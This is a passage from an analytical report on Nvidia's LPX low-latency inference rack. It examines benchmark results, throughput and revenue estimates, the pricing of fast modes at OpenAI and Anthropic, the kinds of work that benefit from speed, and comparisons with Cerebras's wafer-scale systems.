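| SambaNova | 488 | 6.9 |
| Modular | 296 | 11 |
| FriendliAI | 139 | 24 |
| Parasail | 81 | 42 |
| CoreWeave | 64 | 53 |

A developer choosing from that list could find nothing within a factor of six of LPX, but could not buy LPX either.

The listing is also a poor guide to how fast GPUs can run. Modular presumably ran on Nvidia GPUs, since it used Nvidia's 4-bit number format, and it was more than four times as fast as CoreWeave. The difference probably reflects how each company set up its service and how many customers shared a machine. A fairer test of Nvidia's case would run Gemma for one user on a few Rubin GPUs, with speculative decoding and a 100,000-token context. Nvidia published no such measurement alongside the LPX result. By the idealised calculation earlier, four Rubin GPUs might reach about 2,260 tokens per second with a short context.

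### How many users one rack can serve

In its Hot Chips coverage, ServeTheHome reported 11,000 tokens per second (10,996 before rounding). If that is the rack's total throughput, it would be enough for only about three users at the tested speed.

Tom's Hardware understood the figure differently. It describes an on-stage demonstration and presents the number as higher than the speed Artificial Analysis measured, which suggests a single very fast reply. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice president of hardware who gave the talk, called the figure "self-reported" and told the audience that the aim was independent benchmarks they could trust.

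If 10,996 tokens per second is the rack's total output, the rack can produce more, and it was more likely lightly loaded than full. At 62 billion operations per token, that rate would use 0.2 percent of the rack's arithmetic capacity. Even if the rack reread all the weights for every token, it would use less than 1 percent of its memory bandwidth. Fixed delays also seem to take up most of each step, so adding a second or third user to a step should lengthen it only slightly.

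If the figure is the speed of one reply, the system produced a token every 91 microseconds. Each step took 312 microseconds in the simulation of LPX described earlier, so a step would have to yield at least 3.4 tokens. Speculative decoding can do this when the text is highly predictable, and a company can choose such text for a demonstration.

Neither reading gives the number of customers a rack can serve. The rack's memory has room for 12 of the 8-gigabyte caches in the earlier example, so a rough upper estimate for long sessions is 12 users at a time. If all 12 kept the tested speed, which is optimistic, the rack would produce about 41,000 tokens per second.

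In the idealised calculation for Rubin GPUs, a rack of 72 could produce about 154,000 tokens per second from sessions of the same length, but each user would receive only 67. The LPX rack would give each user about 51 times that speed and produce roughly a quarter of the Rubin rack's output. If the LPX rack's total were 10,996 tokens per second, it would produce only a fourteenth. An operator setting prices needs to know which output estimate is more accurate, and Nvidia has not published a curve for Gemma that would settle it.

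A rack generating three replies at a time could still serve many more than three agents, because agents do not generate text all the time. In the illustrative coding task, an agent served at 3,431 tokens per second spends only 29 seconds of its 17 minutes decoding, or about 3 percent. The rack could serve about 100 such agents if their requests arrived at perfectly even intervals.

Real requests arrive in bursts, so an operator would have to leave some capacity free or let users queue. The rack also could not hold 100 large caches in SRAM, so it would have to fetch many of them from slower memory at the start of a turn. The test, which ran one request at a time, did not measure that delay.

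### What the wait for the first token could change

The figure of 3,431 tokens per second excludes the time to first token, which Nvidia did not publish for the LPX system. The company also did not say whether GPUs or LPUs handled prefill in the test, although it recommends GPUs for that phase.

With 100,000 input tokens, the wait is unlikely to be trivial. Multiplying that many tokens by Gemma's weights takes about 6.2 quadrillion operations, which would take one Rubin GPU 0.35 seconds at its theoretical peak. Attention, network delay and the transfer of the KV cache to LPX would add to this. Splitting the work across several GPUs could shorten the wait, as could a later turn in which most of the input is already in the cache. But LPX generates 5,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds, so even a short wait can be a large part of a request's total time.

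Measurements of two of LPX's rivals show the effect. In the autumn listing, Artificial Analysis estimated how long each provider took to return a 500-token answer, including reasoning time. Its figures imply that Gemma generated about 1,740 reasoning tokens before answering, for a total of about 2,240. The next table shows those 2,240 tokens divided by the full duration of the request. LPX's times to first token are assumptions copied from the two rivals.

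| Provider | Speed once the reply begins | Time to first token | Speed over the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 263 tokens per second | 0.46 s | 249 |
| SambaNova | 543 | 3.41 s | 297 |
| LPX, if as prompt as Modular | 3,382 | 0.46 s | about 2,000 |
| LPX, if as slow to start as SambaNova | 3,382 | 3.41 s | about 550 |

SambaNova generated tokens twice as fast as Modular but finished the whole request only 16 percent sooner. These speeds differ slightly from those in the ranking because the listing gives two sets of figures. LPX would remain the fastest in either case, but its lead over SambaNova could range from less than twofold to nearly sevenfold.

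On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis began to count this wait in its published speeds. At the same time, it added agent sessions of many turns, in which the model calls tools for coding and office tasks. It now tests every provider under concurrent load, so requests share the machine as they would in ordinary use. If a provider fails to answer a request, the firm records a speed of zero.

The definition of the headline speed has also changed. It used to be the median for 10,000-token prompts over three days. It is now an equally weighted average, over five days, of four kinds of work: prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the agent sessions. The equal weighting should help LPX if its speed does stay level as the context grows.

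The averaging method could favor its rivals. If a prompt is too long for a provider's service, Artificial Analysis leaves that kind of work out of the provider's average, so a rival that slows down badly on long prompts would get a better headline speed by refusing them.

LPX has no known result under the new method. Artificial Analysis ranks only services that any developer can use, so Nvidia's private system would not qualify. LPX could get its first such result once Nebius's service opens. Artificial Analysis would then also measure how much of each session's input the provider finds in its cache, which is a useful check because the rack has so little memory.

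### Benchmarks built from agent sessions

Two other benchmarks are closer to the work Nvidia intends LPX to do. AgentX, from SemiAnalysis, uses recorded coding sessions. MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures AI services through the same kind of connection that customers use. LPX has no known result on either benchmark.

| | Many turns | Several users at once | Time to first token | Checks the answers | Known LPX result |
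|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis test of LPX | No | No | No | Separately | Yes |
| AgentX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in replayed sessions | No |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

SemiAnalysis released AgentX 1.0 on 24 August, the same day Nvidia announced full production of LPX. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes sessions whose contexts can exceed a million tokens, and in which over 95 percent of the input can be read from the KV cache. Keeping those caches would strain LPX's small memory far more than 50 separate requests did.

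Each benchmark run lasts at least 15 minutes and keeps a set number of sessions running at once. SemiAnalysis explains that each session starts with a main conversation, which may launch subagents, wait for them and then continue. In the original recordings, there were pauses between turns while the agent ran tools or waited for its user. The software preserves these pauses and shortens one only if every session is idle for more than 10 seconds. A very fast chip would therefore finish its part of a session sooner but would still wait through the pauses, much as it would in real use.

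To protect developers' privacy, AgentX replaces the text of their sessions with artificial text of the same length and forces the model to write as many tokens as in the original. This keeps the amount of work equal on every machine, but the replies can't be used to judge whether an agent would have solved its task. The artificial text may also be easier or harder to predict than real code, so the measured speed of a system that relies on speculative decoding could differ from what a developer would get.

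The AgentX results that Nvidia published in August cover only GPU racks. SemiAnalysis's list of tested hardware includes chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but neither LPX nor Cerebras. SemiAnalysis says that it adds new chips as they become available. The tested models don't include Gemma 4 31B, so there is no AgentX result for the same model to compare with the existing LPX speed.

Artificial Analysis has a separate hardware benchmark for agents, AA-AgentPerf. Nvidia reported results there for its GB300 racks.

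According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the consortium released a demonstration version of a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, with results from AMD, Intel, Google, Nvidia and a smaller company, Krai. The results site, MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, plots total throughput against per-user speed. It also shows how both, along with the time to first token, change as more users connect. Charts like these would answer the question that the 10,996 figure leaves open.

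The automation software company Workato worked with several partners on an agent test for MLPerf Endpoints. The test has more than 900 sessions and over 30,000 turns, or about 33 turns per session, with contexts of up to 262,000 tokens. It checks accuracy at three levels so that a system cannot gain speed by cutting its answers short.

Version 1.0 of MLPerf Endpoints followed in November. On 16 November, Nvidia posted that its GPU rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, led the agent results. It filed the post under LPX as well as its other products, but the title mentions only the NVL72. This suggests that the leading entry did not use LPX, although the title alone is not enough to be sure.

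Workato and its partners designed their test around two models that would be particularly informative on LPX because both are mixtures of experts. Kimi K2.6 is from a family of very large models. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, would need eight LPX racks for its feed-forward weights alone. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. It would fit on one rack almost as easily as Gemma, so Nvidia could use it to show how well LPX's fixed schedule handles experts before having to connect several racks.

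## Who pays for faster tokens, and for which work

An LPX rack generates fewer tokens than a rack of GPUs, so an operator has to charge more for each token. Nvidia's fourth premise is that customers will pay enough to make this worthwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic already charge extra for speed. Their price lists are a useful check on Nvidia's projections, although they don't show how many fast tokens customers buy.

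### Nvidia's revenue projection

Nvidia divides the market into five tiers and estimates a price for each.

| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 |
| High | $6 | Hypothetical model, 2 trillion | 128,000 |
| Premium | $45 | The same hypothetical model | 400,000 |
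| Ultra | $150 | The same hypothetical model | 400,000 |

The price rises 25-fold from the high tier to the ultra tier, but speed accounts for only part of the increase because the context also triples. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, Rubin GPUs alone would not reach 800 to 1,000 tokens per second per user, and Nvidia sees that range as an "ultra" product for people willing to spend over $100 per million tokens.

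Nvidia bases its claim that LPX and Vera Rubin together bring in up to ten times the revenue per watt on these tiers. Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Unveils Groq 3 LPX Rack System for Ultra-Low Latency AI Inference* gives the baseline as GB200 NVL72, which is also the baseline for the claim of 35 times the throughput at 400 tokens per second per user. It notes that operators would have to charge much more for quick replies than for bulk processing. The revenue multiple is probably smaller than the throughput multiple because it covers all five tiers, and the older rack is much more competitive at low speeds.

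GB200 is the wrong baseline for an operator who already plans to buy Vera Rubin and is deciding whether to add LPX. Much of the gain over GB200 may come from the new GPUs, since Nvidia also claims that Vera Rubin leads GB300, GB200's successor, by up to 30 times.

How much LPX adds depends on how many tokens the operator can sell at the top prices and how much energy those tokens take. Suppose a share s of tokens sells for $150 per million and the rest for $6, and a fast token takes e times as much energy as an ordinary one. Compared with selling everything at $6,

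revenue per megawatt = (1 + 24s) ÷ (1 + (e − 1)s)

| Share of tokens sold at $150 | Average price | Revenue if e = 5 | Revenue if e = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 1% | $7.44 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5% | $13.20 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | $20.40 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 25% | $42.00 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 100% | $150.00 | 5.0 | 1.25 |

Even if every token sold for $150, the operator would earn ten times as much only if fast tokens used no more than 2.5 times the energy. Nvidia has not published how it assumed sales would split across tiers.

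The previous section's rough estimates for Gemma put an LPX rack's output at 1/14 to 1/4 of a Vera Rubin rack's. If the two racks used the same amount of power, e would be between 4 and 14. Selling all of LPX's output at $150 would then bring in 1.8 to 6.3 times as much as selling ordinary tokens at $6. At $45, it would bring in 0.5 to 1.9 times as much, so selling faster tokens could reduce the operator's revenue. Nvidia's prices are for a much larger model that LPX and GPUs would run together, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is.

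Revenue per watt is a reasonable measure for a company that cannot get more electricity, but it also leaves out the cost of the racks. At 8 bits per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need 16 LPX racks for its weights alone.

### What fast tokens cost today

OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. Its *Flagship models* lists a million output tokens from GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at $5 for batch jobs that can wait, $10 in Standard mode, $20 in Fast mode and $60 in Ultrafast mode. The same number of tokens from GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, costs $50 in Standard mode and $300 in Ultrafast mode. That Ultrafast price is twice the price of Nvidia's ultra tier.

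Very expensive tokens are already on sale without LPX. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, and generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Standard mode. The $300 also pays for the model itself, since even Standard mode costs $50. Ultrafast therefore costs six times as much as Standard, far less than the 25-fold price difference between Nvidia's high and ultra tiers.

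The premium per unit of speed is the price multiple divided by the speed multiple. If it is 1, a customer who pays six times as much gets tokens six times as fast.

| Service | Speed multiple, at most | Price multiple | Premium per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5, fast mode in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, fast mode in Codex | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
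| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, which reported $150 per million output tokens for contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. By Opus 4.8, the fast price had fallen to $50 while the ordinary price stayed at $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Anthropic withdrew fast mode for that model on 30 November. The newer Opus 5.5 costs $40 in fast mode, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*.

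The Codex rows come from OpenAI's *Speed* and count the credits a subscriber uses, not dollars. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives both multiples for GPT-5.6 Sol. The speed of GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's API, which lets developers' own programs use the model, comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026). The same article gives a higher limit for Codex, eight times Standard speed or 300 tokens per second.

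Customers now pay for fast modes roughly in proportion to their maximum speed, or somewhat less, whereas the early fast modes cost much more than that. Actual speeds may be lower. OpenAI's August preview of Ultrafast put GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed at 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times Standard, which implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. For Fast mode, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises enterprise customers only that the median speed will stay above 80 tokens per second 99 percent of the time. At 80 tokens per second, customers pay twice the Standard price for about 1.5 times the speed, or about 1.3 times as much per unit of speed.

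OpenAI is still experimenting with the price of its newest models. In Ultrafast mode, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cost three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. Either the company has spare capacity or it wants developers to get used to the speed before they pay full price. If most of them keep using Ultrafast mode when the price doubles in March, that will be better evidence for Nvidia's premise than any current price list.

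### What a saved hour costs

The premium per token understates what customers pay for the time they save, because faster decoding shortens only part of a task. The example coding task from earlier has 200 turns and generates 100,000 tokens. Suppose a company with a token-based enterprise contract runs it in Codex on GPT-6.1 Sol, and the model rereads an average of 100,000 cached tokens each turn.

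At OpenAI's enterprise rates, the task costs $3 in Standard mode, with $1 for the output and $2 for the 20 million cached tokens, excluding the smaller charge for new input. Ultrafast costs six times as much, or $18. It generates 300 tokens per second, an eightfold speed-up, which implies 37.5 tokens per second in Standard mode. The task therefore takes 22 minutes instead of 61, and the company pays an extra $15 to save 39 minutes, or about $23 per hour saved.

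That is cheap if the programmer would otherwise have waited, but it buys very little if they would have worked on something else. On GPT-6 Astra, the same task would cost $25 in Standard mode and $150 in Ultrafast. At the same speeds as before, each hour saved would cost about $190.

Cached input accounts for two-thirds of the extra charge for GPT-6.1 Sol and four-fifths of it for GPT-6 Astra. The model has already processed this text, but it still costs six times as much. Long caches limit how many users can share a fast machine, so agents with long contexts are also expensive for the operator to serve.

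The value of LPX would depend on how much more time it saves than these services. At the 3,431 tokens per second from the Gemma test, the task would take 17 minutes, 5 fewer than with Ultrafast. To a customer who values time at $23 per hour, those 5 minutes are worth about $2. If the agent reasoned five times as much, LPX would save 25 minutes over Ultrafast, worth about $10, so the best customers for LPX are those whose agents write a lot between tool calls.

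Faster decoding also does little for short requests. Decoding eight times as fast would cut the median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs only from 38 seconds to roughly 25. Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* says the benefit is mainly in output speed, not time to first token.

Customers also pay extra when they switch to fast mode mid-conversation. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard speed, so they pay the full input price for the whole context again. With 200,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, that costs $3.20 before the model writes anything. This discourages developers from using fast mode only for the few minutes when they are watching.

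### Evidence that customers want speed

The largest public commitment comes from OpenAI. In January 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with Cerebras worth more than $10 billion, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (Vaughan, 2026). The first product was the coding model of that name, which generated more than 1,000 tokens per second. The deal shows that a very large seller of tokens expects strong demand for speed, though OpenAI chose a competitor of LPX and could be wrong about its customers.

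Codex-Spark is mixed evidence of that demand. OpenAI described it as less capable than its ordinary coding model, offered it only to subscribers to the expensive ChatGPT Pro plan, and gave it separate usage limits. LLMReference's *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* now lists the model as deprecated and reports that OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. In Ultrafast mode, Sol is less than a third as fast as Spark was. Developers may have preferred a better model at 300 tokens per second to a weaker one at 1,000, which would be bad news for the LPX because it has so far shown its speed only on a fairly small model. But OpenAI could equally have retired Spark because it was old.

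In August, OpenAI brought the idea to a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Cerebras hardware. In OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, says the speed makes it practical for developers to work in a more focused way alongside the models. Access was limited, and OpenAI told applicants in *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* that it would choose customers by their type of work and by available capacity. The queue suggests that demand exceeded supply, but applicants may lose interest once they know the price. The preview had no published price, as Collab365's *A 14x faster model tier is coming* pointed out.

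OpenAI's engineers now use Ultrafast by default when responding to system failures. OpenAI reported in an article of 26 October that they can investigate several possible causes at once without dividing their attention. One engineer likened the difference in speed to that between two equally smart colleagues, one who answers in an hour and one who answers in a minute. The account is believable, but it comes from the company that sells the service, and its engineers probably don't pay list price.

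Customers have reason to monitor their spending, since Nvidia says that agentic systems use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. Anthropic turns fast mode off by default on its Team and Enterprise plans, and an account owner has to enable it. Individual subscribers pay for it separately even when they have unused allowance. OpenAI lets subscribers use their allowance for Ultrafast, but at eight times the normal rate.

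Providers may also struggle to keep charging a premium for speed. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, expects today's fastest mode to be close to the default within one to two years, according to *OpenAI高管预判*, 许's report for the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn. He said OpenAI's ordinary speeds had risen by about 60 percent in three months. Not long before, Codex subscribers had been spending at least twice as many credits for a 50 percent increase in speed.

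LPX would avoid this problem if it stayed far enough ahead of the default, since customers might always pay for the fastest service. But Nvidia's projection also depends on prices. Its $150 tier matches what Anthropic charged for fast output from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic now sells fast output from a newer Opus model for about a quarter of that.

Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt LPX, may find it even harder to charge such prices. Only OpenAI can set the price of GPT-6 Astra, whereas Nebius runs openly available models that any competitor can also offer. Nebius could charge a premium only until competitors matched its speed.

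### Work that keeps someone waiting

Sellers largely agree on when customers should pay for speed. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, rapid changes to code and work with tight deadlines. It recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, batch processing, and automatic builds and tests that run whenever code changes. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that large data-processing jobs and other work that nobody is waiting for often don't need the extra performance.

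| Work | Who is waiting | Main alternative to faster tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging with a programmer present | The programmer | Working on something else meanwhile |
| Diagnosing a system failure | Engineers, and customers of the failed system | Several agents that each check one cause |
| Voice support | The caller | A smaller model or less reasoning |
| Research in which each experiment depends on the last | The next experiment | None, unless the tests can run faster |
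| The same change across hundreds of files | Possibly a programmer | More agents in parallel |
| Repairs that run overnight | Nobody until morning | Standard speed |
| Sorting a million documents | Nobody | Batch processing at half price |

Voice calls have the strictest time limit. People speak about 150 words per minute, or 3 to 4 tokens per second, so almost any machine can generate speech fast enough once the answer begins. But the caller first waits in silence while the model reasons and looks things up. Generating 600 tokens of reasoning takes 10 seconds at 60 tokens per second, 2 seconds at 300, 0.8 seconds at 750 and 0.2 seconds at 3,431. At that last speed, the time to first token and the database lookups probably matter more.

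Some quick decisions need very few tokens, so an agent can make them without a faster chip. OpenAI's Decisions API, for example, has a small model, GPT-6 Luna, answer a question by choosing from a fixed set of options. According to 凤凰网, it handles such requests about ten times as fast as the company's general interface, and developers can use it to route requests or choose an agent's next action.

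For interactive coding, the choice is often between one fast agent and several slower ones. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10 percent of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. A programmer who moves between three agents hardly notices how long each one takes, and pays Standard prices for all of them. Crepezzi and OpenAI's engineers value speed because it lets them focus on one agent instead of switching between several. Testimonials can't establish how much that focus is worth, and it probably varies a lot between programmers.

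Some demand may also be hidden because existing products were designed around slow models. Collab365 describes developers' workarounds, such as adding progress spinners or emailing customers when an answer was ready. A shop that emails its answers has no use for faster tokens today, but it might redesign its service if answers took two seconds. OpenAI is looking for such cases in online shopping, where an assistant could check stock and fix a problem at checkout before the shopper gives up.

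### Agents that work unattended

The most serious objection to Nvidia's case is that speed can matter little for the agents that seem to need the most tokens. When a programmer assigns ten repairs in the evening and reads the results in the morning, faster tokens have almost no value. At 60 tokens per second, ten tasks like the illustrative one would take 7.4 hours if run one after another, and less than an hour if run side by side. Such work is growing quickly. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who had assigned at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

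OpenAI discounts background requests on several models by 30 percent if it may take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40 percent if it may take up to eight. The discount suits a single long request better than an agent loop in which each turn is a separate request. If each turn took the full eight hours, 200 turns would take more than two months. Even unattended agents need tokens reasonably promptly, but ordinary GPUs are fast enough for them.

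Nvidia's best reply is that adding agents cannot shorten a chain of dependent steps. If an experiment's result determines what to try next, a second agent has nothing to do until the first has finished. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments at night and review the results in the morning. OpenAI reports that with Ultrafast, they can run and review several batches in a working day.

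The same reasoning applies at night, when nobody is waiting, if additional rounds improve the result. Suppose an agent tries to speed up a program, and in each round it generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code, then runs tests for two minutes to learn from its mistakes. In eight hours it completes 63 rounds at 60 tokens per second, 154 at 300 and 228 at 3,431.

But the tests cap the number of rounds at 240, so most of the gain comes from speeds OpenAI already sells. LPX would be most useful for long chains of reasoning with very quick checks between them, such as a mathematical proof that a program can verify in a second. With one-second checks, the same agent would complete 86 rounds overnight at 60 tokens per second, 425 at 300 and more than 4,000 at 3,431. At that top speed, the customer would pay for more than 80 million output tokens a night, which comes to over $12,000 at Nvidia's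 ultra price.

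## How LPX compares with rival low-latency chips

Nvidia's fifth premise is that LPX is better than rival chips at generating tokens very quickly. Its main evidence is a roughly fourfold lead over Cerebras on one fairly small model. Cerebras has since launched faster hardware, and OpenAI has used Cerebras machines to serve a much more capable model than the one in the LPX test. Nvidia and Cerebras have been partners since 1 December.

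### A processor the size of a wafer

A factory normally prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. Cerebras leaves 84 of them joined as one huge processor, the Wafer Scale Engine. Xie, Nanos and Kan explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026) that the processor's wiring runs across the strips where the factory would otherwise cut. The processor measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the area of the largest chip the same printing method normally allows. Some of the silicon is always faulty, so Cerebras prints 970,000 small cores, uses 900,000 of them and routes the wiring around the bad ones.

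Half of the wafer is SRAM, 44 gigabytes of it, or as much as 88 LPUs have. This capacity removes most of the traffic between chips. LPX spreads a layer of a large model over many LPUs, which have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start. One Cerebras wafer can hold several whole layers, including all their experts, so partial results stay on the wafer. If the model is too large for one wafer, Cerebras puts the next layers on another, and each token's data crosses between the two only once.

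Cerebras sells its current wafer in two machines. The CS-3 has one wafer, and two CS-3s fit in a rack. The CS-4, unveiled on 18 August 2026, is a rack with three wafers. The table combines Nvidia's figures for LPX with figures from StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* and a comparison by ServeTheHome.

| | LPX rack | Rack of two CS-3s | CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 2 wafers | 3 wafers |
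| SRAM | 128 GB | 88 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 40 PB/s | 42 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Link bandwidth per processor | 2.5 TB/s | 0.15 TB/s | 0.3 TB/s |

A CS-4 rack has about the same amount of memory as an LPX rack and more than three times the bandwidth. The extra bandwidth probably matters less than it seems because, as with LPX, reading memory accounts for little of the time per token. A CS-3 wafer could read all of Gemma 4 31B's weights in 1.5 microseconds at 8 bits per parameter, but at the best speed Cerebras has reported for this model, each token took 540 microseconds.

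The wafer's weakness is its low external bandwidth. A single LPU has several times the link bandwidth of a whole wafer, even after adjusting for Nvidia's practice of counting both directions. Wafers therefore cannot efficiently split the work on one layer. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) concludes that giving each wafer its own layers is the only workable arrangement.

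### What a large model needs

Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a million-token context, needs at least 20 wafers. Serving 256 requests at once takes about 40 wafers, which would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt of power. The minimum of 20 implies that the weights are stored at about 4 bits per parameter, since at 8 bits the weights alone would fill 37 wafers.

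By the same arithmetic, LPX would need 7 racks to hold the weights at 4 bits or 13 at 8 bits. Twenty wafers fill 7 CS-4 racks, so neither design clearly needs fewer racks. Both companies also add ordinary memory for idle KV caches. Each CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of this memory, while a whole LPX rack has 12.

The delay of each crossing between wafers limits how fast a very large model can run. On the CS-3 it is about 5 microseconds, so 20 crossings take 100 microseconds per token, a tenth of the time available at 1,000 tokens per second. The CS-4 cuts the delay to 3 microseconds through a network switch or 2 over a direct link. Cerebras (2026) says the new machine can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters. Such a model would fill about 114 wafers at 4 bits, and the crossings would take 228 of the 1,000 microseconds over direct links.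 The claim is therefore possible, but Cerebras extrapolated it from internal tests and has not measured it.

### Speeds on the same model

The CS-4 uses the same silicon as the CS-3. The Register concluded that Cerebras had raised the clock speed from roughly 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Doubling the clock speed doubles the memory bandwidth and shortens the delays between calculations on the wafer, which matters more if those delays take up most of the time.

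Cerebras's own figures suggest that its speed has less than doubled. In August 2025 it reported 3,000 tokens per second on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*. A year later it cited more than 4,400 on the CS-4, about 1.5 times as fast. Better software may account for some of that gain.

LPX has no published speed on gpt-oss-120b, so Gemma 4 31B is the only model that allows a direct comparison.

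| System | Gemma 4 31B, tokens per second per user | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LPX | 3,382 | 10,000-token prompt, private system |
| Cerebras, June | 1,851 | Prompt probably 10,000 tokens, public service |
| SambaNova, autumn | 488 | 10,000-token prompt, public service |
| LPX | 3,431 | 100,000-token prompt, private system |
| Cerebras, August | 882 | 100,000-token prompt, public service |

Artificial Analysis measured all five. The June result predates the CS-4, and the August one almost certainly came from a CS-3 too. If the CS-4 ran Gemma 1.5 to 2 times as fast, it would reach about 2,800 to 3,700 tokens per second with the shorter prompt, roughly level with LPX. With the longer prompt it would reach 1,300 to 1,800, and LPX would be about two to two and a half times as fast. LPX may therefore still have an advantage with long contexts, but Nvidia's fourfold lead was over a machine that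 Cerebras was already replacing.

Cerebras says that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. The Next Web pointed out that this figure is for one model, gpt-oss-120b, and that Cerebras doesn't name the GPU systems. Dividing the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second by 30 gives about 147 for those GPUs. The vLLM developers got 163 from eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs on a model with more than three times as many parameters. Cerebras compared its machine with GPU services in production, which run large batches to keep costs down. Nvidia's comparison of an otherwise idle LPX with a busy Cerebras service has the same weakness.

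Published comparisons also mix up generations of hardware. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) lists 3,000 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b under the CS-4, although Cerebras reported that speed a year before the machine existed. It also puts results from Groq's existing cloud beside the LPX test, as though both came from the same product.

### Cerebras's work for OpenAI and Amazon

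Cerebras has more experience than Nvidia selling very fast tokens from a specialised chip. OpenAI has contracted for 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing capacity by 2028. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion in January 2026 to help pay for the equipment, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras stock nearly doubles on day one*. A Cerebras executive told VentureBeat that the first model was running about 35 days after the companies announced the partnership.

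That model was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Willison (2026), a programmer with early access, noted that it was a smaller version of OpenAI's main coding model, had a context limit of 128,000 tokens and could not read images. In August OpenAI moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it served on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second.

OpenAI's figure of 750 tokens per second is more useful to a buyer than most of the others because it comes from a leading model in a service for customers. It is far below the speeds Xie, Shan and Chu expect on such models, which are about 2,000 tokens per second for the CS-3 and nearly 4,000 for the CS-4. OpenAI may be running larger batches than the analysts assume, or its model may be harder to run quickly. LPX reached about five times OpenAI's speed with Gemma, but Gemma is a much less capable model, and such models can run much faster. Nvidia has not published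 an LPX result for a model in the same class as OpenAI's.

Long contexts are also difficult to serve on the wafer. Xie, Shan and Chu expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to 256,000 tokens of context on Cerebras, instead of the full million, because the KV caches take up so much SRAM. That would still be enough for most long coding sessions, but not the longest.

Amazon's Trainium chips store a model's weights in HBM, as GPUs do, and Cerebras proposes using them for prefill while its own wafers handle decode. Amazon's cloud division was among the first partners to get Cerebras's software for dividing the work. The connection module on Cerebras's CS-4 can support new network standards without a rack redesign. Xie, Shan and Chu think Cerebras designed the module with Amazon in mind, since Amazon would like to use its own network cards.

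For the largest models, Nvidia mainly proposes splitting each layer, with attention on GPUs and the feed-forward network on LPX. Cerebras says its machines can work this way too, but argues in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) that separating prefill from decode gives the fastest generation. The claim is plausible because this design avoids sending data between two machines several times for each token, but the design also requires enough SRAM for both the weights and the caches. Talpade's chart of the options has no measured speeds.

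### SambaNova, AMD, Google and faster GPUs

SambaNova's chips use HBM and ordinary memory as well as SRAM, so they can hold larger models than an LPU can. They ran Gemma far more slowly than LPX did, but developers can already buy tokens generated on them. The start-up d-Matrix also builds inference cards around SRAM, but it advertises their speed on Llama models, so its figures can't be compared directly with the Gemma result.

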